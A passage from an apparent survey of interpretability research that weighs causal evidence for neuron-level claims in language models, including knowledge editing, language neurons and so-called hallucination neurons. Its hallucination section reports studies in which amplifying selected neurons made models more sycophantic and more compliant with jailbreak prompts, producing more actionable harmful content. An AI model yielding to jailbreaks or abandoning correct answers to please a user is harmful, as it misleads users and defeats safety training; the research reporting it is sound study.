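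This was a real intervention, but it did not include scoring the samples or repeating the procedure on another unit. Holding the unit at an extreme for a whole review is also unusual, since its value normally rises and falls with the sentiment of the passage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the unit can steer the model's writing. Testing whether the unit is necessary would mean holding it at its average while the model continued a half-written complaint. The model might well continue in the same negative tone, because the other units carry so much information about sentiment.

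Work on newer models has moved from single neurons to directions in a model's activations. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative sentiment across a range of tasks, and that intervening on it affects the model's behaviour.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They argued that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" can be traced to between two and five hidden neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the method and test it. Each neuron gets a score:

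score = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to z, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the slopes as the activation rises from 0 to a, so the score equals P(a) − P(0). If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.55 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.05.

Knowledge neurons thus had causal evidence from the start, but it came from zero ablation and had that method's usual weakness, since the neuron that outputs 5 on every input would also get a high score. The number of knowledge neurons found also depends partly on the search. Niu and colleagues require a neuron to reach 20% of the highest score on a certain share of the prompts, and they adjust that share until two to five neurons remain.

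Dai and colleagues reported that zeroing a fact's neurons made the right answer less likely and left other words largely unaffected. Niu and colleagues tried the same search on grammar, where every right answer has an obvious wrong counterpart, such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, including "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular words.

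So the neuron has a real and fairly selective but small effect. Across four sets of sentences, zeroing the selected neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Neurons can contribute to an answer even when the rate of changed answers is low. A neuron that supplies one point of an answer's five-point lead, for example, can't change the answer by itself. But the low rate is evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold the fact, if that means controlling them is enough to control the answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons but that the rest of the model determines the final answer.

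They also question whether the information is grammatical. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, although the word can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, a broader pattern that includes the grammatical rule.

### Editing one sentence about Canada

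ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a more powerful method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights of a whole feed-forward layer instead of a few activations. In Niu and colleagues' tests, it produced the intended new answer at least 96% of the time. But the edits did much worse when the question came in another form, where the answer should also change if the edit had really replaced the fact.

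After GPT-2 XL was edited to give Rome as Canada's capital, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Niu and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use and not knowledge. How well the evidence supports this depends on what counts as knowledge. If the model learned "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two separate associations, a precise edit of the first should leave the second unchanged, and the first could still be stored exactly where the edit was made. The tests show that the edit changed the model's answer to one wording, and they rule out the stronger claim that it changed all of the model's information about Canada.

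### Why can an edit succeed in the wrong place?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally. In one example, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the normal activations in a few neighbouring layers at one word, and see how much of the probability returns.

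If the probability returns, the restored activations carry information about the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it follows that the fact is stored there and should be edited there. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and measured an edit's success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

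ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model. In that layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation in its success to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

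Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the relevant fact. Suppose three layers add 4, 0 and 0 to a running score, and the model answers "Paris" if the total is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. The fact comes from layer 1. An experimenter can get "Rome" by changing layer 1's contribution from 4 to −4, but changing layer 3's from 0 to −8 gives the same total of −4. The second edit works because layer 3's contribution also counts toward the total.

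Ablation reveals a difference between the two layers that editing doesn't. Setting layer 1's contribution to zero removes the model's preference for "Paris", while doing the same to layer 3 changes nothing because its contribution is already zero. Hase and colleagues suggest that real models behave similarly, with information building up gradually over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have added.

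### Random places that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference with attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a model called Alpaca-7B, whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a suitable vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and ran the usual control, making the same kind of edit at random sets of 16 heads. The edit worked much better at the chosen heads.

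They then replaced that simple edit with the best one they could find by training it on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as editing all of them, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these were each enough on their own, although probes had not singled out any of the five.

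The first control was misleading because the search and the simple edit both used statistics of the same activations. Where a probe fails, the vector that separates true from false answers is mostly noise, so the edit fails too. The comparison therefore measured the quality of the edit as much as the importance of the head.

The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds. In Wang and Veitch's formula, an edit writes only through the chosen head, but its strength on each word depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. A head with no information about truth could therefore serve as a channel for the others. The original inference is still weak, because a successful edit at a head that may be only a channel is poor evidence that truthfulness resides there.

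The case for localization is stronger than these results might suggest, provided that the claim is about where the model carries information during a normal run. Restoring activations at the last word of the subject brings back the right answer, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that word than at others. Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on these grounds. They think it shows where information about a fact is carried, which is a different question from where to edit, and they say that failing to predict good editing sites doesn't invalidate its results. The heads that Wang and Veitch started from also kept a slight advantage when the model rated given answers instead of writing its own.

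Editing a component cannot alone establish that it is special. Researchers also have to show that the behaviour depends on the component in an ordinary run and that similar components don't work equally well.

### Language-specific neurons

Some neurons in multilingual models are active mainly on text in one language. A common way to find them uses the entropy of their activation rates:

H = −Σ q_l log q_l

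Here q_l is the neuron's activation rate on language l divided by the sum of its rates on all languages. A neuron that is active on 30% of French words, 1% of Hindi words and 1% of Thai words has an entropy of about 0.28. One that is equally active on all three has an entropy of about 1.10. Researchers keep the neurons with the lowest entropy. Like class selectivity in image networks, this measure describes what activates a neuron but doesn't establish what the neuron does.

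Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether such neurons could help a model apply what it had learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks. One was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, and the other was to answer questions about a passage. They then tested the models in other languages while setting the neurons for the test language to fixed values. For Llama 3.1, the results were:

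| Task and language | Unchanged | Neurons at their average | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Inference, Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Inference, Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| Questions, Vietnamese | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Questions, Hindi | 38% | 40% | 23% |
| Questions, Chinese | 56% | 10% | 33% |

The averages come from Wikipedia text in each language, and the question scores count only exact matches. No setting improved results consistently in either model. Training the neurons didn't help either, nor did training random ones. The training comparison is weak evidence, though, because Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers at the same time, which may have left little for training the neurons to improve.

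They also write that zeroing the neurons hardly harms performance on the tasks. Their figures support this for inference but not for question answering, where exact matches fell by 9 to 33 percentage points across the two models. This may be because the inference task needs only a label, while question answering needs the right phrase in the right language.

The drop for Chinese fits this. When the neurons were fixed at their average values, exact matches fell from 56% to 10%, but a score that gives partial credit for overlap fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were evidently still nearly right.

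### Choosing a language and using it well

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that these neurons affect the output language. Working with 18 languages, the researchers raised each neuron to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in its language. On average, this moved the model's preference from an answer in the original language towards the same answer in the target language more than 90% of the time.

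This measure counts even a slight shift, including when the model still prefers its original language afterwards. Zeroing the English neurons also shifted Indonesian prompts towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, when one would expect a shift away from it. Setting the same neurons to a very low value shifted the prompts towards English in only 5% to 34% of cases. Zeroing these neurons evidently doesn't turn them off, so experiments that zero them may not remove what they contribute.

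A translation experiment gives a clearer picture. Rahmanisa and colleagues asked models to translate from English, either naming the target language or saying only "the target language". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and language | Language named | Language not named | Not named, neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
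| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Indonesian | 30.0 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 21.3 | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Indonesian | 17.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 41.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

In SeaLLMs and Qwen, amplifying the neurons worked nearly as well as naming the language in the prompt, or slightly better. In Gemma, it had very little effect. When the prompt already named the language, amplification changed the score only slightly in most cases and often lowered it. Amplifying the neurons can therefore influence which language some models write in, but it does little to improve how well they write it.

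The effects on other tasks were consistent with this. Amplifying the neurons of the language being tested changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Amplifying those of another language usually lowered average accuracy, by as much as 7 points on one reasoning test.

The two papers don't contradict each other. The first measured how well a model solves a task in a given language, while the second also measured which language the model favours. The word "language" in the neurons' name can refer to either, and the expectation that the neurons would carry skills from English into Hindi relied on that ambiguity.

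### Do universal neurons matter because they are universal?

A neuron seems more likely to be important if training produces it repeatedly from different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They compared activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and called a neuron universal if its best matches in the other models were much closer than its best matches among random mixtures of those models' neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified, and most had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or to medical text.

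Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether these neurons matter to the model's predictions. They examined GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints. About 5% of its neurons were universal, and more than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons, they report, changed them only minimally.

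The second result, which makes the contrast look overwhelming, is hard to believe as described, because it would mean that a language model works almost normally without roughly 95% of its hidden neurons. Zeroing a far smaller share of ordinary units severely damaged Oskin's model. The models differ, but the gap between these results is large enough that somebody should repeat the control before drawing conclusions from it.

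Even if the control is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of universality. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have unusually large weights, so zeroing one removes more from the network than zeroing an average neuron. Weight size could therefore confound the comparison by making a neuron both easier to match across models and more damaging to lose. Universal neurons also usually have strongly negative average inputs and fire rarely. A better control would use many random sets of neurons that match the universal ones in number per layer, weight size and activation rate, and would replace activations with their averages instead of zeros.

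Nandan and colleagues found by far the largest damage when they zeroed universal neurons in the first layer, so the result of a comparison that doesn't match layers could reflect the importance of that layer rather than the importance of universality. Their experiment does establish that universal neurons as a group affect the model's predictions, which a correlation between two models could not show.

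There is more evidence about what one universal type of neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had very large weights but hardly favoured any word over another. They suspected it adjusts the model's confidence. The model rescales its activations just before it computes word probabilities, so a large contribution that favours no particular word shrinks the other contributions and makes the probabilities more even.

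When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, the model became less certain, while the ranking of the right word stayed mostly the same. Twenty random neurons from the last two layers had no such effect. That comparison left out the tenth of neurons with the largest weights, which are most likely to affect the rescaling. But the proposed mechanism explains why large weights would matter, so the omission is less of a problem than it would be for a neuron found only by correlation. Raising the activation also sometimes made the model more certain, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the true mechanism may be more complicated.

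### About 200 ordinary neurons

In all these cases, researchers started from a neuron's label and looked for an effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead started from a behaviour and asked how few neurons could account for it. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

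They estimated each neuron's effect from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest estimates, and judged the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb form, measured as the difference between the two raw scores. Then:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the preference in the intact model, m_none is the preference with every candidate neuron replaced by its average, and m_circuit is the preference when only the circuit's neurons keep their normal activations. If these are 5, 1 and 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else left intact, so its ideal value is 0.

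Both measures came close to ideal with about 200 neurons, a very small share of the model's more than 450,000 hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Their count excludes the attention heads, which still have to carry information from the subject to the verb.

This evidence avoids several of the problems that weakened the earlier claims. The circuit passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity on sentences that weren't used to find it. Replacing neurons' outputs with their averages also avoids crediting neurons whose output is constant. However, the result doesn't show that the circuit is unique, and the test sentences all follow simple templates.

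Arora and colleagues also showed that single neurons can be a useful unit of study. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that translate activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they compared these features with "neurons", they often used the output of a feed-forward layer, where the hidden neurons' contributions have already been mixed together. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from those outputs had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made from the hidden neurons. With a better way of estimating effects, hidden neurons did as well as the autoencoders' features.

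### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 of these by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

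The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the group labeled as the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer, so the evidence for that label is still only what activates the group.

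One neuron from the capital group had a surprisingly large effect across the set of 50 questions. By varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value, Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is the mistake one would expect if the model completed the first step but skipped the second.

This is among the best evidence that a single neuron in a large language model has a specific role. But every prompt asks for a state capital, so the experiment can't show whether the neuron also affects questions about countries, or unrelated text in which "is" precedes a name. Hand-picking 23 of the 257 neurons also favours those that are easy to describe, and the other 234 may account for much of the effect. Arora and colleagues consider a reasonably complete circuit too large for a person to interpret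 easily.

### How the claims failed

Where the older claims fell short, they did so in different ways, and each calls for a different response:

| Result of the test | Cases | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | deleting the sentiment neuron from a classifier; training language neurons to improve a task | remove similar neurons together before concluding that the neuron is irrelevant |
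| An effect on a different behaviour | language neurons, which change the output language but not the skill; edits that change one wording of a fact | rename the neuron or narrow the claim |
| An effect that other components share | edits that make a model truthful at random heads; edits that change a fact at almost any layer | compare with similar components, using equally strong interventions |

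The last kind of failure is the easiest to miss, because the experiment appears to succeed. Claims about universal neurons may turn out to fail in the same way, since nobody has compared these neurons with others that have equally large weights.

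## Do a few neurons cause hallucination?

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, for example by naming the manufacturer of a medicine that doesn't exist. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues published *H-Neurons*, which claimed that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations. The paper also claimed that changing those neurons alters over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of truth or safety. Its third claim was that the neurons arise during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, rather than during the later instruction tuning that turns it into an assistant. By September 2026, several other teams had tested parts of these claims.

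### Scoring and selecting neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. They kept 1,000 cases in which the model was right every time and 1,000 in which it was wrong every time without declining to answer. This left out errors that were just bad luck in sampling. They then scored every neuron on the words that contained the answer:

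score = |z|·‖w‖ / ‖h‖

Here z is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its outgoing weight vector, and ‖h‖ is the length of the whole layer's output. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of length 2, in a layer whose output has length 20, scores 0.05. The score measures only how much the neuron adds to its layer's output, though Gao and colleagues call it a measure of causal efficacy. Later layers may not use what the neuron adds, and the score doesn't show which answer the neuron makes more likely.

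A logistic regression then used the scores to predict hallucination, with this loss:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |θ_j|

The label y is 1 for the answer words of a wrong response and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of hallucination, and θ_j is the weight on neuron j. The second sum is the L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

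The penalty's strength λ determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The procedure therefore already favoured neurons whose suppression did little harm to performance on those questions.

### How well do they detect hallucination?

The selected set was tiny, at about 160 of 458,752 neurons in Mistral-7B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a second classifier on equally many random neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy with random neurons, then with selected ones:

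| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% → 78.4% | 59.4% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% → 83.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% → 82.7% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% → 70.1% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |

The selected neurons did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and four sets of questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things. The gains were smaller, at 8 to 15 percentage points, on the fourth set, which consists of real web questions.

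This shows that selection helps when a detector may use very few neurons, not that the information is confined to those few. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, varied the number of neurons in detectors for medical questions, using one layer at a time. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets did about as well at around 300. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons reached 0.807, against 0.808 for the best selected set. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found the same pattern on general questions, so the information seems to be spread across much of a model.

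### Over-compliance instead of hallucination

To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model:

- accepted a question's false premise
- followed a misleading passage in the prompt
- abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it
- produced harmful content in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training.

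Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. It rose by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

None of these tests measures the rate of false answers to ordinary questions, which is what the neurons had predicted. Gao and colleagues argue that hallucination is a form of over-compliance, because the model supplies an answer when it should admit ignorance. That is plausible, but they assume it in the experiment and do not test it. The test with misleading passages is especially doubtful, since the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage, and a model that does so is arguably following that instruction.

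The scaling experiment also lacked a random-neuron control, although Gao and colleagues had used one for detection. The control matters because tripling any set of activations might make a model less careful. Nguyen's essay *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* reports this control for one of the six models, Gemma-3-4B. Amplifying 38 selected neurons raised compliance with misleading passages by 6.3 points, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. The model's answers ever changed on only 14% of the test items.

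The jailbreak result depended on where the evaluation cut off the model's responses. At 256 tokens, the limit that Gao and colleagues used, Nguyen found that scaling raised the share of harmful responses by 6.2 points. At 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and not statistically significant. With little scaling, the model often began with a long disclaimer, and the short limit cut off the harmful part that followed. Scaling shortened the disclaimers. It also made the harmful responses worse, with the share of highly actionable ones rising from 3.8% to 14.0%. These results are some controlled evidence that these neurons affect over-compliance, but they come from one person's work on one small model.

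### Do the neurons come from pretraining?

Gao and colleagues support their claim about the origins of H-neurons in two ways. They took the classifiers from the instruction-tuned models and applied them, without retraining, to the corresponding base models, which had only been pretrained. The classifiers beat chance in all six base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. They also compared each neuron's weights before and after instruction tuning, and found that the direction of the H-neurons' weights had usually changed less than average.

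The first result shows that the signal exists before instruction tuning. But the comparison was with guessing, which random neurons also beat in the tuned models, so the result doesn't show that these neurons are special in the base models.

The second result has another possible explanation. A neuron's contribution score is proportional to the length of its outgoing weight vector, so the selection may favour neurons with long vectors, which change direction less in any case. Comparing the selected neurons with others whose vectors are of similar length would test this.

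Neither result shows what made the neurons develop. Gao and colleagues attribute them to the training objective, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, but they did not test this by changing the objective. A test would require pretraining two models that differ only in that objective.

### Six domains and a null result

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained H-neuron classifiers in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. Across five models, the classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that different domains involve different hallucination neurons.

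They also scaled the neurons in three models and measured the rate of wrong answers on 200 questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the rate by 0.0019, or about a fifth of a percentage point, and tripling them lowered it by 0.0006. Neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

This looks like a failed replication, but the two studies differ in nearly every step:

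| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's score | size of its contribution, divided by the size of the layer's output | activation times weight length, with its sign and no division |
| Tasks | open-ended questions | open-ended questions in one domain; multiple choice or classification in the other five |
| Outcome of scaling | over-compliance | wrong answers |

The tasks matter most. In the financial domain, the model had to classify a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and a wrong choice counted as a hallucination even though the model had not invented anything.

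Differences in task type may also explain much of the failure to transfer. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured reasoning, but law and science were also the only two multiple-choice tasks. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on open-ended biomedical questions, which differ from TriviaQA in domain but not in task type.

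Some classifiers scored well below chance on tasks they weren't trained on. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign of opposed mechanisms. But both tasks have two possible answers, so the classifier may have learned to detect a "yes". It would then be wrong about most moral judgments if most errors on code were incorrect "yes" answers and most errors on moral judgments were incorrect "no" answers.

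Vaddi and Vaddi's feature counts also contain an unexplained discrepancy. They define the number of features as layers times neurons per layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 32 × 14,336 = 458,752, but they report 917,000, about twice as many. Using two scores per neuron would explain this, but their count for Qwen2.5-3B follows the formula without doubling.

The paper is therefore a weak replication of the original experiments. It didn't measure over-compliance, so it can't contradict that result. But it did test whether the neurons cause hallucination, as the name "hallucination neurons" suggests, and found no effect on the rate of errors.

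### How L1 picks one neuron from a group

A null result could also arise because L1 selected the wrong neurons. Take neurons A and B from the anger example, this time as exact copies of z, and suppose the best prediction of hallucination is 2z. Any two weights that add up to 2 predict equally well, but the penalties differ. An L2 penalty charges for the square of each weight:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
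|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when A and B share the weight, while the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split, so under L1 a trivial difference between A and B can determine which one gets it. If B's values happen to be 1% larger than A's in one sample, a weight of 1.98 on B has about the same effect as a weight of 2 on A. L1 then puts all the weight on B and exactly zero on A, whereas L2 would give A 0.99 and B 1.00. In the next sample, A's values may be slightly larger, and L1 would then pick A as the "hallucination neuron".

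In that example, only B affects the output. A researcher whose sample favoured A will suppress A, see no effect, and may wrongly conclude that no neuron carrying this signal affects the output. The instability therefore weakens both null results and claims that the selected neurons are special.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, published in September 2026, reports that in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neuron selections L1 made across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that L1 left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between pairs of sets was 0.45 to 0.69, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. Two sets of equal size with that overlap would share roughly 60% to 80% of their neurons. At most a quarter of the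 neurons that L1 chose were also among the top-ranked ones under L2. No neuron was selected on all three datasets, but one in layer 16 was selected on two of them and in a medical version of the model.

Small choices in the method also change which neurons are selected. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by two activation scores that detected hallucination almost equally well, but the top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons. Nguyen found that the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the classifier when the penalty was weaker.

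The number of neurons selected is partly the researchers' choice. For the same Gemma model, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 and Nguyen 38, while the September study selected nine on TriviaQA. In the medical models, L1 kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in a single layer. "Under 0.1%" is therefore the share of neurons that is enough for a detector to work, not the share involved in hallucination.

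### Does suppressing them reduce errors?

The September study also reports that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant causal effect. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons suppressed | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

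Suppression had a statistically significant effect in both rows, but it reduced the number of correct answers, when it should have increased it if the neurons caused hallucination. The original claim could still be true if the less compliant model declined to answer more often, since the study graded refusals as incorrect. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would show whether this happened.

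The paper describes the effect as larger than that of random neurons, but its significance test compared suppression only with the unchanged model. The test confirms that suppressing these neurons as a group affects the answers, but not that they matter more than others. On TriviaQA, intervening on random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the selected neurons.

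Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering the selected neurons with steering random ones. Steering the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, and steering random neurons shifted it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Steering the selected neurons did not do significantly better than steering random ones in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, although some combinations had too few hallucinations for a sensitive test.

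The most favourable evidence comes from a study of a narrower kind of hallucination, fake citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and checked each part of them. To handle correlated neurons, they combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty and repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and whose activity correlated positively with errors.

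Suppressing the 224 neurons for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the 78 for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. But suppressing the neurons for years and venues slightly lowered accuracy on those parts. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven more correct titles.

As a baseline, removing a few random neurons out of 1.77 million cut the accuracy of titles to 59.9%. That is a surprisingly large drop, and it makes the selected neurons look better by comparison. Across the five parts of a reference, the selected neurons' advantage over random ones was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

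Even a clearly larger effect than random components produce wouldn't show that a few neurons cause hallucination. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes removing 200 sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons, which changed how a model refused questions far more than removing random features did. A check of the answers showed that the model was inventing more, even though it had seemed better at judging when to refuse. On entities it knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

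### Which of the three claims stand?

Small sets of neurons predict hallucination on open-ended questions well above chance, and several teams have confirmed this in different models. However, the particular neurons are largely interchangeable, and larger sets of randomly chosen neurons predict hallucination about as well.

The claim about over-compliance passed its only controlled test, at least for misleading passages. The neurons' name implies a stronger claim, that they cause hallucination, which has little support. Zeroing them barely changed the error rate in one study, slightly reduced correct answers in another, and improved results only in the small experiment on citations.

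The evidence shows that the signal is already present when pretraining ends, but nobody has yet changed pretraining to find out what produces it.

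## What does strong causal evidence cost, and when is weaker evidence enough?

Nobody has yet changed pretraining to find out where hallucination neurons come from, and cost is a likely reason. Researchers can switch the neurons off with only a finished model, but to find out what produced them, they would need at least two pretraining runs, and usually many more, because runs also differ by chance.

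### From a forward pass to a full rerun

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as many operations. This gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train. Suppose it has 16 layers of 8,192 hidden neurons, or 131,072 in all, and the test prompts are 100 tokens long:

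| Experiment | Operations | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass on one prompt | 2 × 10^11 | one 600-millionth |
| Ablating one neuron on 100 prompts | 2 × 10^13 | one 6-millionth |
| Ablating every neuron in turn on 100 prompts | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2% |
| One branch covering the last 10% of training | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10% |
| One full rerun | 1.2 × 10^20 | 100% |
| Sixteen full runs | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1,600% |

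An ablation sweep takes little compute only when the number of prompts is small. With 5,000 prompts, this sweep would take more compute than training the model. Ablating every *pair* of neurons on 100 prompts would take as much compute as about 1,400 training runs.

Branching from a checkpoint avoids repeating the training that came before it. If the original run is exactly reproducible, the experimenter needs to run only the altered branch. But all branches from one checkpoint share the same early history, so comparing them tests a claim about that checkpoint, not about what training tends to produce from different starting weights.

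### How many runs does a small effect need?

Suppose final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an intervention raises it by 0.25 points. If a researcher compares one altered run with one unaltered run that used a different seed, the altered run will have lower accuracy 36% of the time.

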